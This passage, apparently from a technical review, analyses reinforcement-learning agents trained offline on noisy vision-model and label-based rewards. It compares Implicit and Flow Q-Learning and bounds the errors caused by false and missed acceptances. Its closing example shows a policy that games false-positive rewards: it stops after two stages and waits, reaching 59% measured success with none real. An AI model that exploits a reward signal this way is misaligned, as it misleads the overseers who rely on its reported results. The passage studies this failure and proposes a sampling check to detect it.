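The policy learned from a wrong reward also depends on the learning algorithm. The table compares the success rates, in percent, of the two algorithms that Parac and Ardon trained offline (on recorded data) with the same label-based reward in OGBench-Scene. The imitation policy ignores rewards.

| Task | Imitation | Implicit Q-Learning | Flow Q-Learning | Implicit Q-Learning, true labels |
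|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 60 | 98 | 99 | 98 |
| Close both, then lock both | 9 | 53 | 92 | 97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 4 | 87 | 61 | 86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 1 | 73 | 47 | 72 |

On the closing task, switching from Implicit Q-Learning to Flow Q-Learning recovered most of the performance lost to label errors. Parac and Ardon conclude that Flow Q-Learning is more robust to those errors. The result also shows that the noisy reward still contained enough information to learn the task, though the accurate lock labels probably helped.

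The evidence for general robustness is weaker. On the two cube tasks, Implicit Q-Learning did as well with noisy labels as with true ones, so label errors are an unlikely reason for Flow Q-Learning's lower scores. Flow Q-Learning may be worse at learning those tasks. Without runs of Flow Q-Learning on true labels, its tolerance of errors is hard to separate from its general ability on each task. The two algorithms also used different reward scales.

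A second reward, given when a vision-language model judged the whole task successful, produced the opposite result. Implicit Q-Learning reached 73% on the opening task, while Flow Q-Learning reached only 32%, well below imitation. An algorithm can therefore cope better with one faulty reward than with another.

On most other tasks, agents learned little from this whole-task verdict. With Implicit Q-Learning, they visited three triangles in order in 14% of GeoGrid episodes, compared with 22% for imitation and 100% for the reward machine with labels from the same vision model. If $a+b$ were close to 1, the reward would barely distinguish success from failure, and we would expect results near the imitation level. The comparison with the reward machine does not isolate reward quality, because agents with the reward machine also received its state as an input.

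Offline training limits the search for false acceptances. The algorithm can favour recorded episodes that earned a false reward, but unlike an online agent, it cannot visit new places to find more. In the online GeoGrid experiment, which ran for ten million steps, agents trained on the vision model's labels did as well as agents whose classifier had learned from true labels. Since the classifier was almost perfect, this result provides little evidence about how an online agent would respond to exploitable errors.

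How Parac and Ardon chose their final policies may have provided further protection. They tested the policy at regular intervals during each training run, with about 50 tests of 50 episodes each on OGBench-Scene, and kept the version that performed best. If they measured performance by true successes, as in their reported results, this selection would have screened out a policy that had learned to earn false rewards. A system with no access to true outcomes could not select policies this way.

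### False acceptances compared with missed acceptances

The return formula implies an asymmetry between the two errors. Let $\pi^*$ be the truly best policy and $\hat\pi$ the policy with the highest measured return. Since $\hat\pi$ measures at least as well as $\pi^*$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \text{false acceptances of } \hat\pi \;+\; \text{missed acceptances of } \pi^* ,$$

where both terms are probabilities per episode. Missed acceptances can do harm only if they affect the best policy. False acceptances have to be rare for every policy that training might find. An agent can also adapt to a detector that misses events, for instance by waiting for a second reading, and this usually serves the real task. When it adapts to false acceptances, it moves away from the task.

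This favours a strict acceptance rule, but if the rule is so strict that it misses every success, all policies earn zero reward and the agent has nothing to learn from.

In a GeoGrid test with a true flip rate of 5%, Parac and Ardon gave their filter the wrong error rate. Assuming half the true rate made the filter overestimate the probability of success but did no harm, while assuming double made it underestimate that probability and reduced the success rate to zero.

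In that experiment, too many missed acceptances were much worse than too many false ones, the opposite of what the inequality suggests. This is probably because the agent learned offline and could not look for new false reports. The experiment also changed the belief that the policy received as input, so the reward may not explain the whole effect. The main noise test cannot separate the two errors either, because it flipped true and false labels at the same rate. Propositions hold only about 6% of the time in GeoGrid, so roughly 94% of the flips created false reports.

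In tasks with several stages, the false-acceptance rate depends on how much of the task the agent really completes. In the table, the task has three ordered stages, each lasting one step, and the true-positive rate is 0.95. In the first three rows, the agent then waits for 100 steps at a false-positive rate of 0.01. The last row leaves out false reports.

| Behaviour | True success | Measured return |
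|---|---|---|
| Completes no stage and waits | 0 | 0.08 |
| Completes the first stage and waits | 0 | 0.25 |
| Completes the first two stages and waits | 0 | 0.59 |
| Completes all three in 60% of episodes | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Progress on the first two stages raises the measured return, so the agent learns them correctly. If the third stage is difficult, attempting it can lower the measured return, and the agent learns to stop and wait instead. The agent looks competent for most of the task, and the reward record shows success in 59% of episodes.

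All of this policy's reported successes are false, so checking a random sample of them against the truth would expose it. If 59 successes sampled from a policy are all genuine, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its reported successes are false. This result applies only to the policy that produced the sample, so the check has to be repeated as training changes the policy.
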